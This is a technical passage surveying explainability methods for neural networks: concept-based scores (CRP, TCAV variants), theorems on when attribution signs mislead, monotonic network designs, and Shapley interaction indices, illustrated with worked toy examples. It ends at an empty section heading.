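Instead of summarising finished heatmaps, an analyst can divide each one by concept. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, do this with a method called CRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and passes it back through the network. If neuron *j* has relevance Rⱼ, the neuron *i* below it receives

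Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of *i* times the weight connecting it to *j*, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all of *j*'s inputs. Each neuron hands down what it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

CRP treats each channel of a hidden layer as a concept. To explain one channel, it sets the relevance of the other channels in that layer to zero and continues the backward pass. Suppose a "dog" score of 8 reaches a layer as 6 for a fur channel and 2 for an eye channel. The fur channel gets three quarters of its input from pixel 1, and the eye channel gets three quarters of its input from pixel 2:

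| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur channel | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Eye channel | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ordinary LRP map | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The ordinary map shows only the bottom row, while CRP shows the other two rows, where pixel 2 matters equally through the fur and eyes concepts.

Achtibat and colleagues rank a dataset's images by a channel's relevance to a chosen class, rather than averaging over them, and show the top images as examples of what the channel means. In a VGG-16 network, they examined a picture of a safe with a watermark and found that filter 361 was among the most relevant in the watermarked area. They then used the ranking to show that the network used the same filter for watermarks in several other classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". For "puma", however, the filter responded to whiskers, and for "spiderweb" it responded to the web itself. A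 single description of the filter for all classes would therefore be wrong, and deleting the filter could harm predictions for the classes that use it properly.

They also switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The watermark had helped the network predict "safe" but was not decisive, so the network had other ways to recognise the object. In a user study, people who saw CRP explanations were better than people who saw ordinary attribution maps at judging whether a border around the picture had influenced a prediction.

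The top-ranked images are the extreme cases, so they can reveal a small subgroup that an average would hide, but they don't show how common that subgroup is.

CRP also leaves people to name the channels. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) examined methods that match channels to named concepts and found that the best channel for a concept varied from picture to picture. A label based on a whole dataset can therefore fail for a single input. Their method represents a concept by a weighted combination of channels, and on average it located labelled concepts somewhat more accurately than two methods that rely on single channels.

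### Concept scores that keep their size

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, keep TCAV's user-defined concepts but replace the derivative at one point with Integrated Gradients. If *a* is the input's activations, a′ the baseline's activations, v the CAV and h the predicted probability of the class, their score for one input is

ICS = (a − a′)·v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′))·v dα.

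Like ordinary Integrated Gradients, this score multiplies a distance from the baseline by an average slope, but it measures both along the CAV. If a photograph lies 2 units further along the stripe CAV than the baseline, and the average slope is 0.2 per unit, stripes score 0.4. The photograph's conceptual sensitivity could still be almost zero if the zebra probability is already close to 1.

The score is particularly easy to interpret when the baseline is a′ = a − λv, the input's activations with some of the concept removed. The formula then reduces to h(a) − h(a′), the drop in probability caused by that removal. The class-wide score is the mean over the class, so with this baseline it is the average drop. The scores for different concepts do not add up to the prediction, because the method does not satisfy completeness.

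Schrouff and colleagues tested this on pictures of bars that were red or green and horizontal or vertical. They trained a network to recognise orientation, which it did perfectly on test pictures. Colour was independent of orientation and so could not help, but it was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers. The new scores were close to 0 for colour. For the orientation concept, they were about 0.5 in vertical bars and about −0.5 in horizontal ones. The class mean of 0.5 describes the vertical bars well, but a mean over equal numbers of both kinds would be about zero, which would wrongly suggest that orientation did not matter.

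On synthetic datasets, an irrelevant concept typically had a TCAV score of either 0 or 1, and relearning the CAV from a different sample of examples could flip it. With any one CAV, nearly all inputs in the class gave the same result, so consistency within a class does not show that a concept matters. The new method more consistently gave irrelevant concepts averages near zero, but it needs good CAVs. Cutting the number of concept examples per activation from 30 to 0.1 shrank the gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%.

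The new per-image scores varied plausibly across real photographs. In three hand-picked zebra pictures, "striped" scored higher and "horse" scored lower when the camera was closer. For the class "basketball", the concepts ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had TCAV scores of 1, so TCAV could not rank them. The mean of the new scores ranked ball first and hoop second. TCAV also gave high scores to concepts for gender (0.85) and race (0.91), but the new scores for both were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

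That comparison used the distribution over 100 pictures. This is better evidence than an average, where opposite effects in two groups could cancel instead of widening the spread. But 100 pictures may include few members of an affected group, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that the result does not prove the network is unbiased. In their user study, class-wide explanations alone did not help people predict the network's answers to single pictures, but adding the per-image scores did.

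### Which images enter the average

An average also depends on which members of the class the analyst includes. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, show why this matters. Their method first scores a concept in one image:

1. Compute a CAV as a difference of averages, as PatternCAV does, and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. Add up the image's channels using these weights, and set negative values to zero. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, this is a map of where the network recognises the concept.
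3. Apply Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations, starting from zeros. For networks with more than two classes, keep only the positive attributions.
4. Multiply the attributions by the map and by the channel weights, with negative weights set to zero, and add everything up.

In one example, a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A class-wide score for dalmatians could not have explained that mistake.

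De Santis and colleagues compute a class-wide score by averaging over 200 images. If a concept appears in only some images of a class, they use only images that contain it. For the class "church", they test pews on interiors and steeples on exteriors. The pew score therefore measures how important pews are when they are present, not how important they are across the class. If pews score 0.3 in the fifth of images where they appear and zero elsewhere, their average over all churches is 0.06. Both numbers are useful, but readers need to know which one is reported.

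Discarding negative attributions causes a more serious problem because it can hide the subgroup for which the concept matters most. If the numbers in the 60/40 example were attributions, the 40 values of −5 would become zeros and the average would be 0.006. De Santis and colleagues list the restriction to positive attributions as a limitation.

The main test used networks trained on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a letter tag on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures. The networks then classified pictures with the wrong tags, where low accuracy means that a network relies more on the tag than on the object. The attributions mostly agreed with the accuracy results. They also correctly showed that the network trained only on tagged pictures ignored the zebra tag. That network had learned to classify any picture without a cucumber or taxi tag as a zebra.

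TCAV scores for the objects hardly differed among the first four networks, although the objects' importance relative to the tags varied a lot. The scores correctly indicated that all four networks had learned to use the objects, since each was 95% to 97% accurate on pictures without tags. But the scores could not show how much the networks relied on the objects when a tag was also present.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to collect examples. A language model proposes attributes for each class, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. For one image, ConEx multiplies a map of the concept by LRP relevance. Its class-wide score sums this product within each image, then averages the sums across all images of the class, including those without the concept. A low score can therefore mean that a concept is weak or rare.

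ConEx also drops any concept found in fewer than 15% of a class's images. This removes noise, but it also keeps a shortcut found in only a tenth of the images out of the explanation. The copyright tag on a fifth of the horse images would pass the threshold, but it could appear in the explanation only if the language model had listed it as an attribute of horses.

ConEx did slightly better than the other methods in tests that reveal or delete pixels in order of importance. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its insertion score was 59.1, compared with 58.0 for the next best method. It also led on artificial birds whose parts the researchers could remove one at a time. These tests evaluate explanations of single images, so they are not evidence that the class average is faithful.

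*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) combines TCAV with LIME. It hides random patches of an image, as LIME does, and records the class score and conceptual sensitivity of each altered copy. Two linear fits then give each patch one coefficient for the class and one for the concept. The image's score is the correlation between the two sets of coefficients, multiplied by the image's conceptual sensitivity. A negative correlation and a negative sensitivity therefore give a positive score, which makes the score hard to interpret even before averaging.

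Shukla and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 zebra pictures and compared the results with TCAV:

| Network | Stripes, mean CAVLI score | Stripes, TCAV score | Grassland, mean CAVLI score | Grassland, TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Inception | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The CAVLI paper concludes that CAVLI and TCAV scores follow a similar trend, and it names stripes as the top concept for GoogLeNet and ResNet. Its results contradict this, because the average CAVLI score is highest for grassland in both networks, while TCAV ranks stripes first. A few images with very high grassland scores could cause this reversal, as could noise, and the averages alone cannot show which. Agreement with TCAV would be a weak test of CAVLI anyway, because a local method is supposed to reveal what TCAV leaves out.

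Their other experiment is more relevant. They trained a smile classifier on data in which smiling was correlated with being female, then averaged the scores separately for four groups. The average was 0.013 for smiling women and between 0.004 and 0.007 for the other groups. These differences are tiny and have no error bars, but reporting averages by subgroup is an easy way to find out whether one score holds for everyone, if the analyst knows which subgroups to check.

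### Checking a class score against its members

The simplest check is to publish the distribution of per-image scores next to the class score, along with the share of images whose score has the same sign as the mean. Schrouff and colleagues' comparison with shuffled labels also works for a single image, so an analyst can count how many images in the class have a score that chance would rarely produce. If the distribution has several peaks, clustering the images by their scores on many concepts may show which images belong to each peak. Clustering can find groups in noise, so the groups should appear again in new images.

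Researchers could test the summary methods themselves by training one network to rely heavily on a tag that appears in a fifth of a class, and another to rely weakly on a feature that every member has. The average effect would be the same in both, and a method would fail the test if its summaries of the two networks looked identical. De Santis and colleagues came close to this design when they trained networks on partly tagged pictures, but they compared average attributions with accuracy over whole classes instead of checking each picture.

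Where a concept can be removed from individual images, the measured changes show whether the class average is good enough. In the 60/40 example, using the mean of −2 for every image misses the true sensitivity by about 2 for the majority and 3 for the minority, so per-image scores are useful. But if per-image scores predict the measured changes no better than the class mean does, the differences between the per-image scores are probably noise, and the class-wide score describes each image better.

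## Does a positive score mean that more of the feature raises the output?

The model f(x) = 3x − 2x² has one feature. Its output is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so any complete method must give x a score of +1 when explaining the output at x = 1. But the slope there is 3 − 4 = −1, so someone who increased x because of its positive score would lower the output. The output peaks at 1.125 when x is 0.75, and by x = 1.1 it has fallen to 0.88.

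The contribution and the slope are both correct, as in the earlier toy model, where they differed only in size. Here they have opposite signs, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what to change.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user could correct for this by reading the scores more cleverly, for example by looking at all of them together or by using a threshold other than zero. (One of the four researchers, Been Kim, also led the work on TCAV.) They prove that for complete and linear methods no such reading is reliable, given two assumptions:

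1. The class of possible models is rich enough that a model can keep its behaviour near the input and take a different shape further away. Piecewise linear functions can do this, so ReLU networks can too.
2. The baseline, whether a single input or a distribution, puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Here, "linear" means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The ordinary linearity axiom, which requires that scores add when models are added, would not be enough. A method could give x₁ its slope and x₂ whatever remains of the difference from the baseline. That method would satisfy the ordinary axiom and be complete, but the slope could be read exactly from the score of x₁.

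The theorem treats the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature raises the output or lowers it. A test looks at the scores and answers "raises" or "lowers", possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "raises" among all models in the class where that is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "lowers" among all models where that is correct. For every test based on the scores of a complete and linear method,

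specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "raises" 70% of the time already achieves this, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The idea of the proof is that changes far from the input can produce any scores at all:

1. Take two models, each a sum of one function per feature. Near the input, the first rises with the feature in question and the second falls.
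2. By completeness and linearity, the score of feature *j* is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. Changing fⱼ only at values far from xⱼ changes the average, and therefore the score, but not the slope at the input. If 10% of the baseline's weight lies in the changed region, raising fⱼ there by 50 lowers the score by 5.
3. Use such changes to give both models identical scores.
4. The test now has to treat the models alike. If it answers "raises" with probability *q*, its sensitivity is at most *q* and its specificity at most 1 − *q*.

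With a baseline of 0, the functions x and 3x − 2x² both give a score of +1 at x = 1, but increasing x from there raises the first function and lowers the second.

The same reasoning applies to other questions about how a model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to recourse (finding a change that would improve somebody's outcome) and to detecting spurious features, which a model should not use.

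### From the worst case to ordinary models

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures. A single unusual model in the class is enough to make them low, and training may never produce that model. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show how often the scores are misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time even for a simple family of polynomials, which can't change in elaborate ways far from the input. The proof assumes that the feature's average over the baseline is zero.

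Suppose a model is ax + bx², with *a* and *b* drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, and x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the baseline distribution. At x = 1, the score is *a* and the slope is a + 2b, and their signs differ for 35% of models. The signs differ for half of the models at x = 0 and for only 11% at x = 2. In this family of models, the score's sign is least reliable as a guide to the slope's sign when the input is near the average, and more reliable when it is far from it.

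The other evidence comes from experiments that tested how well attribution scores supported conclusions about networks' behaviour. The researchers used eight datasets, with ten retrained networks for each and 20 test inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

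These were ordinary trained networks, so the reply that the theorem describes only the worst case is much weaker for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The better results on tabular data fit Han and colleagues' finding that slope methods do best when the changes are small and random. The failure on images is harder to explain, because the theorem does not cover the gradient, which is not complete and is exact for an infinitely small change. The changes that mattered in the image tests were presumably too large for the slope to predict their effects well.

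### A theorem about rankings

A newer impossibility theorem is easy to confuse with this one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. In the proof, two correlated features are interchangeable, so training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another, equally good, that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so it is unstable.

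They checked the theorem in the proof language Lean and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%, but left interchangeable features tied. These results concern rankings, not the signs of scores, so a feature could keep the same rank through every retraining and still have a positive score where the slope is negative.

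Caraker and colleagues also mistakenly describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

### A different question

SHAP's defenders can also argue that it was not designed to answer this question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), although critical of SHAP, acknowledges that Shapley methods are not explicitly meant to show people how to change their behaviour. It describes a person whose only feature, x, is 1 and whose output is 2. The comparison value is 0, so x scores 2. A person who wants a higher output can't tell from this score whether to raise x or lower it.

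This reply is correct but incomplete. People given a list of positive and negative factors will naturally treat it as a list of things to increase and decrease, so whoever presents the scores becomes responsible for preventing that misreading.

Changing the baseline can make scores a better guide to how changing a feature affects the output. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) compares an input with similar inputs that received the opposite outcome, instead of with the whole dataset, so the scores describe the differences that separate a person from the outcome they want. In simulations, people who acted on these scores did better than with the usual baselines, whether they changed features at random or in proportion to their scores, and under two measures of the effort a change requires. The scores still describe only changes between the input and those alternatives.

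### What extra knowledge about the model adds

The proof of the impossibility theorem needs models that can bend freely. If the user knows that the model cannot bend much, a score says more. For one feature, suppose that the slope changes by at most β per unit, and that the input lies a distance *d* above the baseline and scores φ. The average slope over that distance is φ/d, so the slope at the input is at least

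φ/d − βd/2.

For 3x − 2x², β is 4, *d* is 1 and φ is 1, so the bound is 1 − 2 = −1. The slope at the input is also −1, so the bound cannot be improved. With the same β and *d*, a score above 2 would have guaranteed a positive slope.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of knowledge more generally. It starts with the set of functions that the model could be, given its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it rules out enough of these functions to make the set less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels.

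By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have any slope at one point and behave differently right beside it. Limiting only the gradient's size doesn't help, but also limiting how fast the gradient changes does, for the same reason that β helps in the formula above.

SHAP depends on the model's behaviour over a much wider area, but it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This is true even for sums of one deep tree per feature, where each SHAP value is exactly that feature's own function minus its average. Although these scores are accurate, they don't limit what the model does elsewhere. SHAP becomes informative for a single tree of limited depth.

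Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could publish a guarantee with each explanation, such as a radius within which the gradient changes only slowly. Users could then work out how far from the input they can trust the slope. But establishing the guarantee for a large network may take more work than producing the explanation.

### Asking the model directly

To find out what happens when x rises from 1 to 1.1, one can run the model at 1.1. In the opening example, that single evaluation gives 0.88, which answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. They show that this can outperform much more complex attribution methods.

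A user with a range of changes in mind can try random changes from that range on the model. If at least 5% of the allowed changes would improve the outcome, the probability that 60 random changes all miss them is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Many attribution methods need at least 60 model evaluations for a single explanation.

A user who queries the model directly needs access to it, has to decide which changes are realistic, and learns only about the changes they try. With thousands of pixels, there are far too many combinations to test, so attribution scores may still help the user decide where to look first.

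### Models that only go up

If we know that the model never decreases when feature *i* increases, and the input's value xᵢ is above the baseline's value x′ᵢ, then we know the sign of the feature's score.

- For the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, each term compares two inputs that are identical except that one has xᵢ and the other x′ᵢ. The output with xᵢ is at least as high, so no term is negative, and neither is their average.
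- For Integrated Gradients, the score is the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ times an average slope. The distance is positive and the slope is never negative.

In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) proves both results. By the same argument, if the input is below the baseline, the score is zero or negative, even though more of the feature still raises the output. For example, the model 2x at x = 1 with a baseline of 3 has a score of −4 but a slope of 2. So interpreting the sign of a score requires knowing whether the input is above or below the baseline.

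When the baseline is a distribution, a feature value above the average can still get a negative score. Let x be 0 for 90% of the data and 10 for the rest, and let the model be x², which rises throughout this range. The average of x is 1 and the average output is 10. An input with x = 2 is above average, but its SHAP value is 4 − 10 = −6.

The guarantee can fail when the method fills in absent features from matching inputs. Suppose the data consists of (0, 1) and (1, 0) in equal numbers, and the model is 3x₁ + x₂. At (0, 1) the output is 1, against an average of 2. Each feature determines the other, so the method splits the difference of −1 equally between them. x₂ therefore scores −½, even though the model increases with x₂ and x₂ is at its highest value.

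Even where the guarantee holds, the sign may add no information. An engineer who built the model to increase with a feature already knows the direction and learns only the size of the contribution from the score. The sign is informative to someone who knows that the model is monotonic in the feature but not whether the output rises or falls with it.

A feature's score can also fall when the feature and the output both rise. Chen uses the model x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which increases with both features. With the baseline (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 1) to (3, 1) raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. This happens because the output is less sensitive to x₁ along the path to the new input. The Shapley value with the same baseline rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and Chen shows that it always satisfies demand monotonicity, which Integrated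 Gradients violates in this example.

Integrated Gradients does better than the Shapley value on a different requirement, which compares two features. For example, the model min(x₁ + x₂, 1) treats its two features identically. At the input (3, 1), the Shapley value gives each feature ½, so x₁ gets a third as much credit per unit as x₂. Integrated Gradients gives them ¾ and ¼, so both get the same credit per unit. Chen therefore recommends the Shapley value when only the direction of each feature matters, and Integrated Gradients when one feature should always count for more than another.

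### How to build a monotonic network

The oldest way to ensure that raising an input never lowers the output is to use non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) gives the argument. Raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer, and the activation function cannot turn a higher sum into a lower value. The same is true in every later layer, so the output cannot fall.

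Usually only some features should affect the output in a fixed direction. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method in which the engineer marks each feature with 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for unrestricted. The first layer makes the weights positive for features marked 1 and negative for features marked −1, and leaves the weights for features marked 0 unchanged. All later layers use non-negative weights.

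With ReLUs alone, this recipe is too restrictive. The ReLU is convex, meaning it only bends upwards, and adding and stacking such functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, so the network can't represent min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. Activation functions that bend downwards solve this. For example, min(z, 0) never decreases, and 1 + min(x − 1, 0) equals min(x, 1). *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* criticises earlier designs for depending on very specific activation functions and tries to relax that requirement.

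Other designs get the same guarantee in different ways:

- *Max-monotone networks*, from *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), take the maximum of several weighted sums with non-negative weights, pass it through a small monotonic network, and take the minimum over several such branches. Maximums and minimums both preserve order.
- Some networks learn a positive slope and integrate it. A function with a positive slope everywhere can only rise.
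- Lattice networks interpolate between the entries of a learned table, with constraints that keep the entries in order. Companies have used them in ranking systems.
- Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna's network learns a curve for each connection and forces every curve to rise, whatever values training chooses.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reviews earlier work on the integration and lattice designs. It also describes training a network without constraints and then proving that it is monotonic, or finding violations and repairing them. For the learned curves, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report accuracy competitive with the best monotonic networks in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, so guaranteeing monotonicity need not reduce accuracy much when the true relationship is monotonic.

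If training only penalises violations of monotonicity, the network is not guaranteed to be monotonic. Its output may still decrease at some inputs as the feature increases, and a positive score there can indicate the wrong direction.

### Three things called "monotonicity"

Papers on attribution often say that a method "satisfies monotonicity" or "scores well on monotonicity". Neither statement means that the model is monotonic.

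| What "monotonicity" describes | What it requires | What follows for the slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The output never falls as the feature rises | It is never negative |
| An attribution method (an axiom) | If a feature has at least as large an effect in one model as in another, it scores at least as high there | Nothing |
| An explanation (a grade) | Features with higher scores have larger effects when someone adds or removes them | Nothing |

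The monotonicity axiom compares a feature's scores in two models. It is the last of the three conditions in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof for the Shapley value, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls it "monotonicity". For the models x and 3x − 2x² at x = 1, adding the feature raises both outputs from 0 to 1, so the axiom requires equal scores. The scores are equal, even though the slopes at that point are 1 and −1.

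Mucsányi and colleagues say that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies both this axiom and completeness. That result also needs a symmetry condition, because a method that always adds the features in the same order and credits each with the resulting change in output satisfies both requirements too.

Versions of the axiom for Integrated Gradients compare slopes instead. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require that if a feature's slope in one model is at least as large as in another, everywhere between baseline and input, its score per unit is at least as large too. They extend the comparison to pairs of different features and prove that, for smooth models, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies this extended axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy. Setting the second model to a constant gives the earlier result about signs, that if a feature's slope is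 never negative, neither is its score. The axiom lets a user infer something about scores from slopes, but not the reverse, which is what the user in the opening example needed.

Metrics called "monotonicity" vary more in what they measure. The one in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) checks whether adding features with positive scores raises the probability of the class. A score of +1 for x in 3x − 2x² passes this check because moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output, even though the output falls once x exceeds 0.75. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) adds features in order of their scores and counts how often a feature brings a larger improvement than the next one.

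*DocXEval* (2026) measures monotonicity as the rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores and how much the output varies when the features change. Reversing the sign of every score would not change this correlation, so a method could get a perfect result for monotonicity even if every sign were wrong.

### The sign of a TCAV score

TCAV avoids the problem in the opening example because it has no baseline. A positive conceptual sensitivity means that a tiny step along the CAV raises the class score. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to TCAV either, since changing the model far from an input doesn't change the gradient at that input.

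Even when the TCAV score is high, adding a lot of the concept can lower the output. Suppose that moving a zebra photograph's activations a distance *s* along the stripe CAV changes the zebra logit by 0.4s − 2s². The conceptual sensitivity is the slope at s = 0, which is 0.4, so the photograph counts as positive. But the logit rises by at most 0.02, at s = 0.1, and is back to its starting value at s = 0.2. A step of 1 lowers it by 1.6. If every photograph in the class behaved this way, the TCAV score would be a perfect 1, even though any step longer than 0.2 would lower the zebra logit for all of them.

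This is an inference from the definition of a derivative, not an experimental finding about zebras. Günther and colleagues prove a supporting result for gradients with respect to a model's inputs. The same reasoning should apply at the chosen layer, because the part of the network after it is also a function of a list of numbers. In a ReLU network, the sign holds exactly until the step reaches the next linear region, and the TCAV score gives no information about how far away that region is.

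Instead of taking a derivative, the RCAV method of Pfau, Young and colleagues (*Robust Semantic Interpretability*, 2021) adds a vector of length α along the CAV to the activations, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in the class probability. They tested it on a network that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes, trained on data where the cancerous tissue had higher contrast. They measured the network's true sensitivity to contrast by changing the contrast of each image by 3%. RCAV's ranking of the images by sensitivity had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking, while TCAV's had a correlation of −0.09, no better than chance.

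Pfau and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that TCAV's straight-line approximation fails even for small changes. With a step a hundred times smaller than usual, RCAV still ordered 81% of image pairs correctly, compared with 45% for TCAV at the same layer. The average change in probability also grew in proportion to the step from α = 0.1 to α = 10, as it would along a straight line. Other differences between the methods may explain more of the gap. For example, the researchers describe TCAV's scoring as a cosine similarity, which discards the gradient's length and so can't distinguish a sensitive image from an insensitive one. TCAV also did better at three other layers, where it ordered 68% to 70% of pairs correctly.

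Between α = 10 and α = 100, the average change grew fifteenfold instead of the tenfold expected from a linear response, so curvature does begin to affect the result for large steps. An analyst can check for this by plotting the class score against the step size for a sample of images and noting where the score switches between rising and falling. But very large steps are hard to interpret because they may produce activations that no photograph would.

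## Feature interactions and what single scores leave out

At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature a score of ½, whether the function is the product x₁x₂ or the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, compared earlier. A reader who takes a score as the effect of removing that feature will be right about the average but will expect only half of the true drop in the product, which falls from 1 to 0 when either feature is removed.

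A feature can get a score of 0 even when it affects the model's output. By the linearity axiom, each feature in the model x₁x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 gets a score of ½ − ½ = 0, but the output is 0 when both features or neither are present and −½ when only one is.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", since removing "never" turns the praise into criticism. The scores don't show that the two words are positive only as a pair.

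### Scores for pairs

Interaction methods usually start from the same function as SHAP, v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. For features *i* and *j*, and a set T of other features that are already present, the joint effect is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The interaction between two features is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each one separately. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, then starting with no features present, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for their product and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for their average.

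A negative interaction value means the features are partly redundant. Kang and colleagues explained why a vision-language model described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball". Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball, while patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other.

With more than two features, δᵢⱼ(T) can depend on T. The Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, takes a weighted average over every T that leaves out *i* and *j*:

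Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × δᵢⱼ(T),

where M is the number of features. In the two-feature example, T can only be empty and has a weight of 1, so the index is 1 for the product and 0 for the average. The index also equals the Shapley value of *i* when *j* is always present, minus its Shapley value when *j* is always absent.

The index distinguishes the two models but violates completeness. For the product, the Shapley values of ½ and ½ already sum to the full output of 1, so adding the interaction of 1 brings the total to 2.

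### Two ways to restore completeness

The Shapley value is the only method of scoring single features that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry (equal scores for interchangeable features). When pairs of features are also scored, many methods satisfy all four axioms, so researchers have to add another requirement.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, require that a pure interaction among several features give nothing to smaller groups of them, except groups of the largest size that the explanation includes. When that size is two, a single feature scores v({i}) − v(∅), its effect on the baseline by itself. A pair scores

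(2/M) × Σ δᵢⱼ(T) / C(M − 1, |T|).

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead require the scores to predict the model's output as closely as possible for all sets of features. They choose the scores φ that minimise

Σ μ(S) × (v(S) − Σ φ_T)²,

where the inner sum covers every single feature and pair inside S, plus a constant for the empty set. The weights μ(S) are those of Kernel SHAP, and the fit has to be exact for the empty set and the full set.

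For the two-feature product, both methods give 0 to each feature and 1 to the pair. They can differ when a model has interactions among three or more features, because an explanation limited to single features and pairs has to assign the effects of larger interactions to them. The table applies the formulas to two models with three on/off features, all switched on. One is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃, and the other is a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least two features are on.

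| Model and output | Method | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with a triple product, 9 | Shapley values and interaction index | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| | Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| | Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Majority vote, 1 | Shapley values and interaction index | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |
| | Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| | Faith-Shap | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |

For the majority vote, Shapley-Taylor assigns all the credit to pairs, which seems right because one vote alone can't produce a majority. Faith-Shap, the other complete method, assigns it all to single features. Its scores predict outputs of ⅓ for one vote and ⅔ for two, when the true outputs are 0 and 1, but no other complete set of scores for features and pairs has a smaller weighted error.

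Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their own method, Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair reduces it by 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the actual values of 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 because one person alone achieves nothing. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the total payoff of 5.5, so each of the 55 pairs gets +0.1, which wrongly suggests that people work better together.

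Another way to restore completeness is to subtract half of each pair's Shapley interaction index from the Shapley values of its two features. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that, for the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, this can give a feature a negative score even though it raises the output by 1 on its own. They say this happens when c is above 3, but their formulas give a score of 1 − c/6, which is negative only when c is above 6. Faith-Shap gives the same scores for this model, so the objection applies to it too.

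Shapley-Taylor is therefore better for measuring how each feature alone changes the baseline output, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output when an arbitrary set of features is missing.

### Integrated Hessians

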